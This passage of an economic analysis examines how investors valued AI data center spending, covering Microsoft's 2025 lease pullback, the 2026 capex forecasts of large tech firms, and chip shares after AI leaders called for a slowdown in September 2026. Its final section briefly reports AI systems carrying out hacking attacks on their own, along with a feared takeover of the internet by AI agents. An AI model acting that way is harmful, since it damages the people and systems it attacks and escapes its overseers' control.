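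The headlines gave a poor picture of where Microsoft was slowing. The 2 GW consisted of non-binding letters of intent, according to Patel and colleagues, and Microsoft kept about 5 GW of binding leases due to start between 2025 and 2028. They thought the leasing freeze would matter only from 2027. The bigger change was Microsoft's freeze on 1.5 GW of construction at its own sites, which it had planned to open in 2025 and 2026. SemiAnalysis had also told its clients about the abandoned leases on 17 December, two months before TD Cowen's first note. Some investors therefore had time to trade on the news before February, which would make that month's reaction smaller than the full effect.

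### Oversupply, OpenAI or a change of plan

TD Cowen initially said Microsoft had ordered too much data center space. Mark Moerdler of Bernstein said this might have happened because managers who had struggled to find capacity during the shortage signed up for more future space than they needed, even at high prices.

Microsoft could have been short of data centers and still have had excess capacity. Goldstein (2025), in *The research note that's raising eyebrows*, quotes the analysts' suggestion that some of the excess was in areas where the capacity was "not fungible to cloud", meaning that ordinary cloud customers could not easily use it. For example, a remote site built to train OpenAI's models does little for a European bank that needs its data kept nearby. Microsoft also lacked space in 2025, while the space it was dropping was for later years.

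By March the analysts attributed the leasing pullback largely to Microsoft's "decision to not support incremental Open AI training workloads", according to Bisnow's *Microsoft Canceling Data Center Leases, Walking Away From Deals, Analysts Say*. They still saw signs of oversupply in the cancelled leases. In January Microsoft had given up its exclusive position and kept only a right of first refusal on OpenAI's new capacity. OpenAI then told investors that Stargate, its venture with SoftBank and Oracle, would supply three quarters of its computing power by the end of the decade, according to a report by The Information cited in Quartz's *Microsoft is canceling data center leases, analysts say*.

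How much of this pullback was voluntary is less clear. *Microsoft's AI Strategy Deconstructed* (Ontiveros, Patel and Xie, 2025) attributes it to slow construction as well as caution. Oracle broke ground on a site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, in May 2024 and began running it in September 2025, while Microsoft's site in Wisconsin was still not operating more than two years after work started. A customer that needed capacity quickly would have gone elsewhere regardless of what Microsoft wanted.

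Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, gave a third account in November 2025. On the Dwarkesh Podcast he said that Microsoft did not want to be "a hoster for one company". Because new generations of chips need different power and cooling, he preferred to spread construction over several years rather than build for a single generation. He also wanted more capacity in places such as India, the United Arab Emirates and Europe, which fits badly with TD Cowen's finding in February that Microsoft was moving a considerable part of its international spending to the United States. The shortage was also obvious by then, and Nadella had good reason to present the pause as a considered plan.

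Jordan Klein of Mizuho Securities called the cancellations "business as usual" for a company spending $80 billion a year, and pointed out that Microsoft had never signed many of the deals.

The change in Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI explains the most. It accounts for why Microsoft dropped training sites while it was short of cloud capacity, and why Oracle's leasing rose as Microsoft's fell. Neither Microsoft nor the analysts gave AI safety as a reason.

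### Google and Meta take the sites

Through inquiries in March, TD Cowen found that Google was taking up the capacity Microsoft had given up in international markets and that Meta was doing the same in the United States (Babu and Lamba, 2025, *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe*). This is direct evidence that total building can stay the same when one company cuts back, because the developer still has the land and the power connection and needs only a new tenant.

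Ontiveros and colleagues name Oracle, Meta, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon among the companies that took Microsoft's sites. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told Bloomberg that Microsoft had backed away from a proposal to rent more capacity and that CoreWeave had found another buyer. By April, Applied Digital was in advanced talks with other tenants for its North Dakota site.

OpenAI's demand also moved, to Oracle. Hyperscalers leased 7.4 GW in the United States in the third quarter of 2025, more than in all of 2024, according to TD Cowen figures in CRE Daily's *Hyperscale Leasing Boom Drives Record Data Center Growth* (2025). Oracle leased 5.4 GW of that, largely for OpenAI, which was more than twice the capacity Microsoft had walked away from in six months.

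Total data center building may have fallen even if other companies took over the sites Microsoft gave up. Google and Meta had already announced their 2025 budgets, of $75 billion and up to $65 billion, before the March note. If they took Microsoft's sites instead of others they would have leased anyway, they built no more than planned and the total fell by Microsoft's share. Record leasing later that year makes a lasting drop unlikely, but leasing might have been higher still if Microsoft had not pulled back.

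Rivals could not take over the construction that Microsoft had paused on its own land, such as a field in Ohio that it returned to farming. Those pauses probably reduced the computing capacity that opened in 2025 and 2026, even if some of the builders and electrical equipment went to other projects.

A company that slowed down hoping to slow the whole industry would therefore get very different results depending on what it cut. If it gave up leases while rivals were short of sites, those rivals could be using the space within a year or two. If it kept the leases and left the buildings empty, rivals would have to look elsewhere, but the company would still be paying rent.

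### The shortage that followed

Microsoft repeatedly pushed back its forecast of when it would have enough capacity. The January 2025 forecast comes from Data Center Knowledge's *Microsoft Cloud Growth Constrained by Data Center Shortage*, the next two from Microsoft's earnings calls, and the last from Directions on Microsoft (2026).

| Date | Chief financial officer Amy Hood on capacity |
|---|---|
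| January 2025 | The shortage should end by June 2025 |
| 30 April 2025 | Some shortage of AI capacity will last beyond June |
| 29 October 2025 | The shortage will last until at least June 2026 |
| 29 July 2026 | Demand still exceeds supply, with no date for relief |

In April, Hood had expected Microsoft's capex to grow more slowly in the financial year to June 2026 than in the year before, but in October she said it would grow faster. "I thought we were going to catch up. We are not," she told analysts on that month's call. Microsoft also signed deals to rent chips from neoclouds, including Nebius and Lambda. Ontiveros and colleagues call this the worst option, because Microsoft pays the neocloud's profit margin before it can earn its own. The Associated Press reported that by March 2026 Microsoft was taking on a Texas project that OpenAI had turned down.

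Microsoft almost certainly lost revenue by pulling back, but most of the early loss probably came from freezing construction. Hood said in October that for several years Microsoft had lacked space and power for its chips more than the chips themselves. The 1.5 GW of its own sites planned for 2025 and 2026 would have eased that shortage, while the abandoned letters of intent were mostly for later years.

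The pause's effect on Azure's growth is hard to measure. In January 2026, Microsoft CFO Amy Hood said that Azure, which had grown 39%, would have grown by more than 40% if it had received all the chips installed in the previous two quarters, according to Converge Digest. This confirms that Azure had more demand than capacity. But the chips Azure did not receive went to Microsoft's Copilot assistants and its own research, so the figure reflects how Microsoft divided its existing capacity and can't be used to estimate how much it would have had without the pause.

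The largest estimate concerns Oracle's contracts with OpenAI, worth more than $420 billion. Ontiveros and colleagues calculate that these will bring Oracle about $150 billion of gross profit, or $30 billion a year for five years. They say this would have raised Microsoft's annual gross profit of $194 billion by over 18%, although $30 billion is nearer 15% of that figure. They put Oracle's return on the capital invested at 20%, against 35–40% for Microsoft as a whole. A 20% return is still well above the 10% discount rate used earlier, so the business would have added value if OpenAI paid in full. Nonpayment was a real risk, since close to half of Azure's revenue would have come from OpenAI. In October 2025, Nadella said Microsoft was still turning away some demand it could serve because it was "not in our long-term interest", according to Yahoo Finance's *Microsoft beats estimates as Azure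 growth hits 40%* (2025).

The share price reaction in February does not show whether investors saw this cost coming. On the standard deviation assumed earlier, only an abnormal return of more than about 3% would stand out, which is $90 billion for a company then worth about $3 trillion. At a 10% discount rate, losing $30 billion a year for five years is worth $114 billion, or about $92 billion after tax at Microsoft's rate of roughly 19%. The loss is smaller still after deducting a return for shareholders on the money tied up in chips. So even if investors had foreseen the entire loss and marked the shares down for it in one day, the fall would have been hard to tell from chance.

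The falls in supplier and power company shares are firmer evidence because so many fell together, and by several times as much as the market. They show that investors took one company's pullback as a warning about the whole industry, a fear that record leasing later in 2025 proved wrong.

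## Spending forecasts and share prices in 2026

In 2025, investors learned about Microsoft's abandoned leases from outside analysts. In 2026, the large AI builders updated their own capex forecasts with each quarter's results. Share prices fell after most of these updates, whether the forecast had gone up, stayed the same or come down. Microsoft's shares rose both times it lowered its forecast, but the reasons were an accounting change in July and supplier delays in October. None of the companies announced a decision to build less AI capacity.

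Technology companies usually publish results just after the stock market closes, so the first reaction comes in after-hours trading, when few people trade and prices can swing widely. Amazon's shares fell by as much as 11% in the hours after its February results but closed 5.5% down the next day, according to Bisnow's *Why Wall Street Is Punishing Amazon, But Not Google* (2026). Most of the price changes in the tables below are from after-hours trading, so the next day's close could have been quite different.

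### Higher forecasts

The forecasts are for capex in calendar 2026, in billions of dollars.

| Date | Company | Forecast | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 February | Alphabet | 175–185 (analysts expected 119.5) | Over −6% at first after hours, over −3% early the next day | Cloud revenue up 48% |
| 5 February | Amazon | 200 (128 spent in 2025) | Up to −11% after hours, −5.5% at the next close | Cloud growing more slowly than rivals' |
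| 22 April | Tesla | About 20 → over 25 | −3.7% by the next midday | Almost no profit from cars |
| 29 April | Alphabet | 175–185 → 180–190 | Rose after hours | Cloud revenue up 63% |
| 29 April | Meta | 115–135 → 125–145 | About −6% after hours | Revenue above estimates |
| 22 July | Alphabet | 180–190 → 195–205 | −7.1% at the next close | First negative free cash flow, cloud revenue up 82% |
| 29 July | Meta | 125–145 → 130–145 | −7.5% after hours | Free cash flow down 91% |
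| 21 October | Meta | 130–145 → 135–145 | Nearly −7% the next day | Negative free cash flow, legal settlements |

Shares fell after seven of these eight announcements, but the size of the fall had little relation to the size of the increase. The midpoint of Alphabet's February range was $60 billion above the analysts' estimate in *Alphabet shares drop amid increasing AI fears* (2026). The shares dropped more than 6% at first, Fortune (2026) reported, but were down only a little over 3% early the next day. In July the midpoint of the new range was only $12 billion above the consensus of $187.8 billion, according to S&P Global (2026), but the shares closed down 7.1%.

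Meta's year followed the same course. In late January it said it would nearly double its capex, and investors did not sell. In July and again in October it raised only the bottom of its range, by $5 billion, and its shares fell by about 7% each time. McConnell and Muscarella found the same weak link between the size of a change and the price move. Meta's free cash flow had weakened by the autumn. Gerut's *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026) describes legal settlements and AI spending squeezing both profit and free cash flow, and 中新经纬's *Meta人工智能支出导致自由现金流为负，股价暴跌近7%* (2026) mentions growing worry about the company's credit. Advertising was still doing well, with average prices up 14% according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026).

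Alphabet's fall in July is the clearest reaction to a higher forecast, because a closing price is available ($317.69, according to AllMind's *Stock Market Today, July 23* (2026)) and the rest of the results were strong. Alphabet was worth about $4.1 trillion beforehand and lost almost $300 billion in a day after adding $15 billion to its spending forecast. Wasting all of the extra money would have cost shareholders $15 billion. If investors had expected Alphabet to waste an extra $15 billion every year forever, the loss would have been $150 billion at a 10% discount rate. Other news may explain the rest of the fall. Alphabet had also said that spending would increase significantly in 2027, and had reported negative free cash flow for the first time since it went public in 2004.

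Some of the fall may not have been specific to Alphabet. Microsoft's shares lost 2.24% that day and Meta's 3.36%, Webull (2026) reported. Subtracting their average from Alphabet's fall leaves about 4.3%, or $180 billion. This estimate has the same benchmark problem as the Larkfield example, since Alphabet's news may have caused Microsoft and Meta to fall too. Investors may have expected the two rivals to lose customers, as in Chen and colleagues' study, or feared that they would have to raise their own budgets, as Meta did six days later.

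The reason a company raises its spending forecast also matters, and the total doesn't show it. Alphabet's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, attributed the July increase mainly to capacity arriving sooner, according to Webull (2026), so Alphabet was paying earlier for at least some equipment it would have bought anyway. Meta attributed its April increase to more data center capacity and higher component costs, according to The Next Web's *Alphabet and Amazon outpace Meta in AI* (2026). Paying more for the same chips is bad for investors whatever they think of AI capacity, so a fall in the share price in response to higher component costs isn't evidence of whether they like that capacity.

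Tesla, the electric car maker, is also building AI data centers and humanoid robots. Tully (2026), in *Tesla stock dives on news that it earned next to nothing*, calculates that its basic car and battery business made only $21 million in the first quarter, excluding income from regulatory credits and bitcoin. The evening it reported these results, Tesla also raised its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion and warned that free cash flow would be negative for the rest of the year. Its shares had fallen 3.7% by midday the next day, which could easily be a reaction to the profits alone.

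### Steady and lower forecasts

If investors simply wanted less spending, shares should have done well when companies held their forecasts or reduced them.

| Date | Company | Forecast, $ billion | Share price | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April | Amazon | About 200, unchanged | Fell after hours | 12-month free cash flow down 95% |
| 29 July | Microsoft | 190 → about 175 | +9% after hours | Azure up 43%, earnings above estimates |
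| 21 October | Tesla | Over 25 → over 20 | +2%, then −2% or −3% after hours | Unexpected positive free cash flow, possible merger with SpaceX |
| 28 October | Microsoft | About 175 → about 170 | +2.5% to +4% after hours | Azure up 48%, earnings above estimates |
| 28 October | Alphabet | 195–205, unchanged | Over −10% after hours | Advertising growth below some forecasts, $8.7 billion investment loss |
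| 29 October | Amazon | 220, unchanged | −5% to −7% after hours | Weak profit outlook for the holidays |

Shares fell after four of the six and rose after the other two, both at Microsoft. Among hyperscalers that had a strong cloud quarter, the biggest drop in either table came when Alphabet left its forecast unchanged.

Microsoft's shares rose 9% in July when it cut its spending forecast by $15 billion, adding roughly $250 billion to its market value of about $2.8 trillion. The cut can't have contributed directly to that gain, because it came from reclassified leases. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft's stock rises 9% on strong Azure revenue growth* (2026) suggests that investors were relieved to see no increase in its forecast like those at its rivals.

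Most of Microsoft's 9% rise must have come from its results, because relief about spending could explain less than half of it. Suppose investors had thought there was an even chance that Microsoft would add $15 billion to its planned spending, as Alphabet had a week earlier. If they thought all of that money would be wasted, learning that it would not be spent was worth half of $15 billion, or about 0.3% of Microsoft's value. If they feared a 7% drop like Alphabet's, the relief was worth about 3.5%, and that is generous because Alphabet's drop had other causes. Microsoft earned $4.74 a share against an estimate of $4.24, and would still have beaten the estimate without 27 cents of unusual gains, most of which came from its stake in Anthropic. UBS's *Tech earnings point to a broader AI trade* (2026) adds that the cloud unit was growing at its fastest pace in four years and that Microsoft expected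 it to speed up further.

Microsoft's October reduction only postponed $5 billion of spending by about half a year. That saves some $0.25 billion in interest, which is negligible for a company of its size, though the delay matters more to suppliers and their lenders. If anything, the reduction was slightly bad news, because Amy Hood said on the same call that demand still exceeded supply (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft's cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending*). Microsoft also published Azure's revenue in dollars for the first time, and the figure was $33.17 billion, against the $32.32 billion analysts had forecast (Wheatley, 2026, *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*). That is a much likelier reason for the rise in its share price.

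Alphabet and Amazon kept their 2026 spending forecasts in October, and both said that spending would increase significantly in 2027. With two months of the year left, the 2026 figures could hardly change much, so investors had good reason to give them little weight. Both companies also reported other bad news. Alphabet's revenue was slightly below estimates, and its search and advertising revenue grew 12%, slower than some analysts had expected (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). Amazon's advertising business and holiday profit outlook both missed forecasts (Herrera, 2026, *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*).

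### Tesla's $5 billion

Tesla's October reduction comes closest to a company choosing to spend less during the AI boom. The finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, attributed it to efficient management of capital and said Tesla planned to pay for its investment mainly out of operating cash flow, according to 财联社's *特斯拉Q3财报* (2026). Tesla did not say what it would spend less on, according to Reuters' *Tesla cuts spending before potential SpaceX deal* (2026).

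Tesla's cut is still a weak example of restraint. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) quietly cuts 2026 capex guidance to $20B*, notes that Tesla began the year with a forecast of about $20 billion, so the October figure only undid April's increase. Tesla had spent $13.0 billion by the end of September, so reaching $25 billion would have taken about $12 billion in one quarter, more than double its largest quarterly spending ever. The new forecast is also a minimum, and Tesla still planned to have 400 megawatts of AI training capacity running by the end of the year.

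Tesla's free cash flow for the quarter was $1.5 billion. It would have been about $0.5 billion without a rise of about $1.0 billion in equipment and construction that Tesla had recorded but not yet paid for.

Tesla's shares rose 2% after hours on the unexpected cash and better margins, then reversed and traded 2% lower, or 3% lower according to 财联社. The shareholder letter included the good results but not the cut in planned investment, which was in a regulatory filing and the earnings call. So investors may have bought on the results and sold on learning that the company would invest less. Tesla was then worth around $1.4 trillion, so a swing of four percentage points was more than $50 billion, ten times the money saved.

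That reading fits the event studies in which companies with good investment opportunities lost value when they cut investment. Nearly all of Tesla's $1.4 trillion value rests on businesses that barely exist yet. Tully estimates that the cars and batteries account for $32 billion of it, at a generous valuation. Ryan Lee of Direxion, which runs funds tied to Tesla, told Reuters that the lower capex suggested "less of an 'all-in' approach to the AI arms race" than people would expect from Elon Musk. But investors had other possible reasons for concern. Musk said on the call that Tesla would need at least a year to reach a rate of a million robots a year, and investors were also thinking about a merger with SpaceX, which needs far more capital.

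Within six months, Tesla changed its spending forecast by $5 billion twice, once up and once down, and its shares fell both times. The direction of the change alone can't explain both declines.

### What separated the companies

In February, analysts attributed the different share price reactions to differences in AI revenue. Google's cloud business was growing at 48% a year, Amazon's AWS at 24%, and Microsoft's Azure at 39%, a little slower than the quarter before. Amazon's shares fell, as Microsoft's had a week earlier, after it spent more in the quarter than it had projected. Jeffrey Favuzza of Jefferies told Bisnow that the alarming case was a jump in capex "without an equivalent positive shock in revenue". The Next Web applied the same reasoning to Meta in April. Alphabet and Amazon rent computing power to outside customers, so investors can see the revenue it brings in, while Meta uses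 most of its capacity for its own apps and advertising tools.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, objected that percentage growth is a poor way to compare a large business with a smaller one. April's figures support this. AWS's quarterly revenue was $8.2 billion higher than a year earlier and Google Cloud's was $7.7 billion higher, although Google Cloud had grown by 63% and AWS by 28%. Alphabet's shares still rose that evening, while Amazon's fell. Schwab Network's *Stock Market Today* (2026) attributed Amazon's fall to weaker cash flow.

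By October revenue from the cloud no longer explained much.

| Company | Rise in quarterly cloud revenue over a year | Free cash flow | Revenue against estimates | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $15.6 billion | Burning cash | Slightly below | Over −10% |
| Amazon | $13.0 billion | −$42.4 billion over 12 months | Slightly below | −5% to −7% |
| Microsoft | $10.8 billion | Positive | Above | +2.5% to +4% |
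| Meta | No comparable business | Negative | Above | Nearly −7% |

Alphabet added the most cloud revenue but lost the most market value, and its shares kept falling the next day, according to *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Free cash flow explains the share price moves better than cloud revenue does. Microsoft expected its free cash flow to stay positive through its 2027 financial year, and it was the only one of the four companies whose shares rose. But it was also the only one expecting positive free cash flow, so we can't separate that effect from other factors specific to Microsoft. Revenue surprises also fit every case except Meta.

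With only 14 announcements from five companies, it is easy to find a rule that fits afterwards, and some of the announcements came a day or a week apart while the whole market was falling. An index of the "Magnificent Seven" (the four large builders plus Apple, Nvidia and Tesla) lost 4.8% the day after Alphabet's July results, its worst day since April 2025, according to Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026), in *Big Tech earnings slam into a market in revolt over AI spending*. I still give cash the most weight, because the mood changed between February and July as the cash ran out.

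Free cash flow depends on capex, though, so the two are not separate explanations. A company that spent $20 billion less on data centers would report $20 billion more free cash flow, at least until the missing capacity reduced its sales. Amazon's operations produced $168.3 billion over the 12 months to September, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, and it would have had to invest about a fifth less to break even. On its earlier free cash flow figure of −$7.6 billion, a cut of a tenth would have been enough. Jassy told investors that Amazon could afford the programme and expected AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, with $578 billion of signed orders waiting. Building a fifth less would put some of that at risk.

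UBS estimated in July that the hyperscalers' capex would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter, which raised the chance that they would spend less in 2028 than in 2027. Such a slowdown would come from a shortage of cash, and investors would have expected it for more than a year.

### Apple, which never joined in

Apple is the closest thing to a control. It spent about $13 billion on capex in its 2025 financial year, roughly a tenth of what Amazon spent in calendar 2025, and it pays model developers to power its AI features instead of building the capacity itself. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to score how deeply companies have adopted AI, based on their annual reports. Since 2023, every member of the Magnificent Seven except Apple has received the top score. The score measures how a company describes its use of AI,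 not how much AI capacity it builds, but Apple's lower score matches its reputation as a laggard.

That reputation hurt Apple for much of 2025. In March it postponed an improved version of its assistant, Siri, that it had announced the year before. Its shares rose only about 9% over the year, while the S&P 500 rose 16%. Investors changed their minds in 2026. The 2026 figures run to late July and exclude dividends.

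| | 2025 | 2026 to late July | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | +9% | +23% | +34% |
| Alphabet | +65% | +1% | +68% |
| Amazon | +5% | About 0% | +5% |
| Meta | +13% | −10% | +2% |
| Microsoft | +15% | −21% | −9% |
| S&P 500 | +16% | +8% | +26% |

Apple trailed the index by about 8 points in 2025 and led it by about 15 in 2026. Its spending policy was the same in both years, so low spending alone can't explain the swing. The obvious candidate is a change in how investors viewed other companies' spending. Jason Lemire of Bold Wealth Partners told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that investors used to want more capex but "now it is the less the better".

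The timing makes this look less like a settled judgement. Apple was up only about 7% for the year before it gained 15% in July. Nearly all of its lead came in a few weeks when an index of chipmakers lost 17% and investors leaving AI shares needed somewhere to put their money. Over the whole 19 months, Apple beat the market and three of the four large builders, but it did much worse than Alphabet, which had spent heavily throughout.

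Even a longer lead for Apple would be weak evidence about slowing down, because Apple has no cloud customers who might leave for a rival, no half-built sites, and no minimum payments on capacity it doesn't want. A hyperscaler that cut its budget to Apple's level would have all of these problems. Apple's approach also depends on other companies building data centers, since it can buy AI models from developers who run them there. If everyone slowed together, Apple would have less to buy, probably at higher prices. Even though it stayed out of the race, Apple has had to raise the prices of MacBooks and iPads because of the builders' demand for memory chips.

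### Steady spending is not restraint

The rise in Microsoft's shares on two evenings in 2026 does not show that investors reward spending discipline, because Microsoft was still increasing its spending. It spent $41 billion in the quarter to June, up 69% on a year earlier, and $45.2 billion in the quarter to September, and it expected to spend more than $50 billion in the last three months of the year. Its spending plan did not change in July, but the plan already included this increase.

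The growth that investors liked also came from earlier building. Azure could add $10.8 billion to its quarterly revenue only because Microsoft had spent the preceding years opening data centers and filling them with chips. A company that had held back in 2025 would have had less growth to report in 2026. Microsoft experienced this on a small scale when it ran short of data center space after its pause.

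An example with Larkfield shows why the two situations need separating. Suppose investors expect it to spend $50 billion on chips that last five years and to gain $20 billion of annual revenue from them, a third of which goes on running costs. In one version, it spends as planned but gains $23 billion a year. After running costs, the extra $3 billion is worth $2 billion a year, or about $7.6 billion today over the chips' five-year life at a 10% discount rate. The share price rises even though the budget hasn't changed, and a headline might credit the company's spending discipline.

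In another version, Larkfield chooses to hold back, spending $45 billion and gaining $18 billion. It saves $5 billion but gives up $1.3 billion a year after running costs, which is worth almost exactly $5 billion today. The share price should hardly move, though it would fall if rivals also picked up some of Larkfield's existing customers. The first version doesn't help predict the second, and every steady or lower forecast from Microsoft in 2026 resembles the first.

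Investors did not see a company slow AI investment for safety in 2026, but some said what they would want to know if one did. Haris Khurshid of Karobaar Capital, commenting on Tesla's reduction, said that lower capex is good news only if it doesn't sacrifice future growth. He wanted to know whether the spending had merely moved from one quarter to another or the projects were well behind schedule. A company that slowed for safety would instead have to tell him that it had customers and had decided to make them wait.

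## Share prices after calls for an industry slowdown, September to December 2026

On Saturday 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow the improvement of their most capable models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX publicly agreed. On Monday an index of chip shares fell by almost 6%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which buy the chips, rose in morning trading. Unlike that year's spending forecasts, this news was about slowing down for safety, but the executives had only made statements, and nobody cancelled an order. Two months later Anthropic sold shares to the public while Amodei was still making the same argument, so investors could value a lab whose chief executive wanted to slow down.

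### What the AI leaders said

Amodei wrote after AI systems had shocked the industry by carrying out hacking attacks on their own. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage (APA, *US-Börsen schließen mit eingedämmten Verlusten*, 2026). He proposed outside assessments of models, shared safety standards and international rules (第一财经, *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元*, 2026). In a CBS interview the next day, he said an obvious difficulty was that American companies might slow down while China did not (정, *뉴욕증시, 반도체주 급락...'AI 개발 속도조절론' 영향*, 2026).

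Altman told Fortune that safety standards were "not at a place" to push AI capabilities much further (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*). Neither Altman nor Amodei announced a halt to any training. President Trump called the safety threats "a hoax" on Monday, Reuters reported, so a slowdown imposed by the American government also looked unlikely.

Investors had a day and a half before the first markets opened. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026), published that Sunday, reported that market watchers expected chip shares to fall and then recover, because demand for chips, energy and computing power still exceeded supply.

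### Who fell and who rose

The selling began in Asia. SoftBank, a major Japanese investor in OpenAI, lost 10.7%, and South Korea's Kospi index lost 3.3%, according to Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026). 财新网's *全球芯片、AI股齐跌 Anthropic、OpenAI等呼吁放缓AI引发恐慌* (2026), published after the Seoul market closed, reports the falls in Korean and Chinese AI shares. AP's *Asian are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge* (2026) reports smaller losses for the two Korean memory makers, 5.3% for SK Hynix and 2.8% for Samsung, probably from earlier in the day.

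| Company | Business | Share price on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank | Investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| SK Hynix | Memory chips | −6.3% |
| Samsung Electronics | Memory chips, electronics | −4.1% |
| Zhipu | Chinese AI lab | −9.1% |
| MiniMax | Chinese AI lab | −6.5% |
| Soitec | Materials for chips | −12.6% |
| Aixtron | Chipmaking machines | −11.2% |
| Infineon | Power chips | −7.7% |
| ASML | Chipmaking machines | −7.3% |
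| Nvidia | AI chips | −3.4% |
| AMD | AI chips | −4.4% |
| Broadcom | AI and network chips | −4.8% |
| Micron | Memory chips | −5.3% |
| Intel | Processors | −5.6% |
| Marvell | Network chips | −7.3% |
| CrowdStrike, Palo Alto, Okta | Cybersecurity | +12% to +14% |

The Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, the usual measure of chip shares, closed down 5.86%. Nvidia did better than the index, and companies that supply chip factories did worse. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking machines, fell by at least 7.1%. This is what one would expect if investors feared slower growth in chip orders more than an outright drop. Factories need new machines mainly when they expand, so if chip output grows by 20% a year instead of an expected 40%, orders for expansion equipment halve even though output is still rising.

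Before the American market opened, Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon were all down about 1%. By late morning Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta about 1.4%, while Amazon was down about 1.6%. Alphabet and Meta probably finished higher still, since they make up well over half of the S&P 500's communication services sector, which closed up 2.79%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Microsoft's closing price can't be inferred from the technology sector's 1.67% fall, because that sector also contains the chipmakers.

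### How much of the fall was about AI

The S&P 500 fell 0.48% that Monday. Nvidia's share price usually swings much more than the market's, so suppose its beta is 1.8:

Expected return = 1.8 × (−0.48%) = −0.86%

Abnormal return = −3.36% − (−0.86%) = −2.50%

Nvidia was worth about $5.26 trillion on the Friday, so about $131 billion of its $177 billion loss was abnormal. If its abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2% on an ordinary day, a fall at least that large would happen about one day in ten, so Nvidia's loss alone is weak evidence. The chip index is stronger evidence. Assuming the same beta and standard deviation, its abnormal return was −5.0%, and a fall at least that large would happen on fewer than one day in a hundred.

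The S&P 500 fell partly because AI shares did. Technology makes up roughly 35% of the index and communication services roughly 10%. The rest of the index fell by about 0.3%. Nvidia's abnormal return against that benchmark is −2.8%, which is close to its abnormal return against the full index.

The same 0.3% fall helps show how much the day's other news affected share prices. Saudi Arabia had shut a pipeline, and Brent crude traded above $108 a barrel that morning before settling at $105.68. The yield on ten-year American government bonds passed 5% for the first time since October 2023 and ended the day at 4.987%. Traders put the chance of a rate rise on Wednesday at around 90%. All of this is bad for shares in general, but the sectors least connected to AI barely fell. Even at a beta of 1.8, news that lowered ordinary companies' shares by 0.3% would have lowered chipmakers' shares by about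 0.6%.

Higher interest rates hurt fast-growing companies more than others because more of their profit lies far in the future. That might account for somewhat more of the chipmakers' loss, although higher rates would also have hurt Alphabet, whose shares rose. In South Korea, which imports almost all its oil, the energy news probably mattered more.

Timing raises another doubt, because most of Nvidia's loss came before Amodei published anything. Nvidia reached a market value of $5.55 trillion on 4 September and lost 8.3% over the five trading days to 14 September, but it had already lost about 5.3% by Friday 11 September. Some of that earlier loss may have been a reaction to other safety warnings. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned with a warning that AI might kill everyone by the end of the century, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also spoken out about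 safety. But investors had worried for some time that AI shares had risen too far, and an estimate that begins on 14 September can't separate those worries from the warnings.

### Why would a cloud company gain?

Gil Luria, who heads technology research at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, gave Roytburg this explanation. As long as AI keeps improving very fast, Microsoft, Amazon and Google must keep building data centers to meet demand. If progress slows, he said, "they'll just all stop building data centers and just digest what they have." Their revenue and profit could keep rising while capex fell. Companies that sell or lease out the equipment, such as Nvidia and CoreWeave, would lose out.

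Luria compared this with Amazon's warehouse pullback after the pandemic. The comparison is a little generous, since lower capex accounted for only about a fifth of the improvement in Amazon's free cash flow between 2022 and 2023. His prediction, which uses the word "all", refers to a gain from a joint slowdown, because he thinks either everybody races or everybody agrees to slow.

If Alphabet was worth about $4 trillion, the rise of almost 2% in its shares added about $75 billion. A joint slowdown that let it halve its $200 billion annual budget for two years without losing revenue would save it $200 billion. For that saving to explain the whole rise, investors would have had to put the chance of a joint slowdown above one in three. Luria himself doubted that one was happening. Part of the rise must have had another cause, and some of it may have been chance, because Alphabet's shares often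 move by 2% in a day.

Dan Ives, a technology analyst, offered a different explanation, writing that a slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic would give software companies, Meta and other model developers time to catch up. This would help explain the gains at Alphabet and Meta, which train their own models. But in his account the companies catching up keep buying chips, which gives no reason for chip shares to fall.

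Amazon should have been a good test of Luria's idea because it was the biggest spender of the group, already had negative free cash flow, and stood to save the most by stopping. Its shares fell 1.6% in one morning. Investors may have been thinking of its dependence on Anthropic, which owes it at least $110 billion under their cloud contract and would have less reason to buy more than the minimum if Anthropic slowed. This is a guess, and a fall that small needs no special explanation.

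Ives also pointed out that China was not slowing. Z.AI, a leading Chinese lab listed in Hong Kong as Zhipu, had just raised $5 billion. Yet Zhipu's shares fell 9% that day and MiniMax's fell 6.5%. Zhipu was issuing new securities, which usually lowers a share price, but MiniMax apparently was not. If traders had expected Chinese labs to take the business that American labs gave up, MiniMax's shares should have risen.

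Analysts who thought chip investors had overreacted mostly pointed to the difference between training a model and using one. Researchers at the brokerage Bernstein argued that a slowdown is not a pause, and that demand for AI chips now comes more from inference (running finished models for customers), where supply is still short. Erik Kratz of Arena Private Wealth went further, telling Reuters that a credible safety framework would make long-term building easier to finance. He thought the risk was that governments would overreact with regulation.

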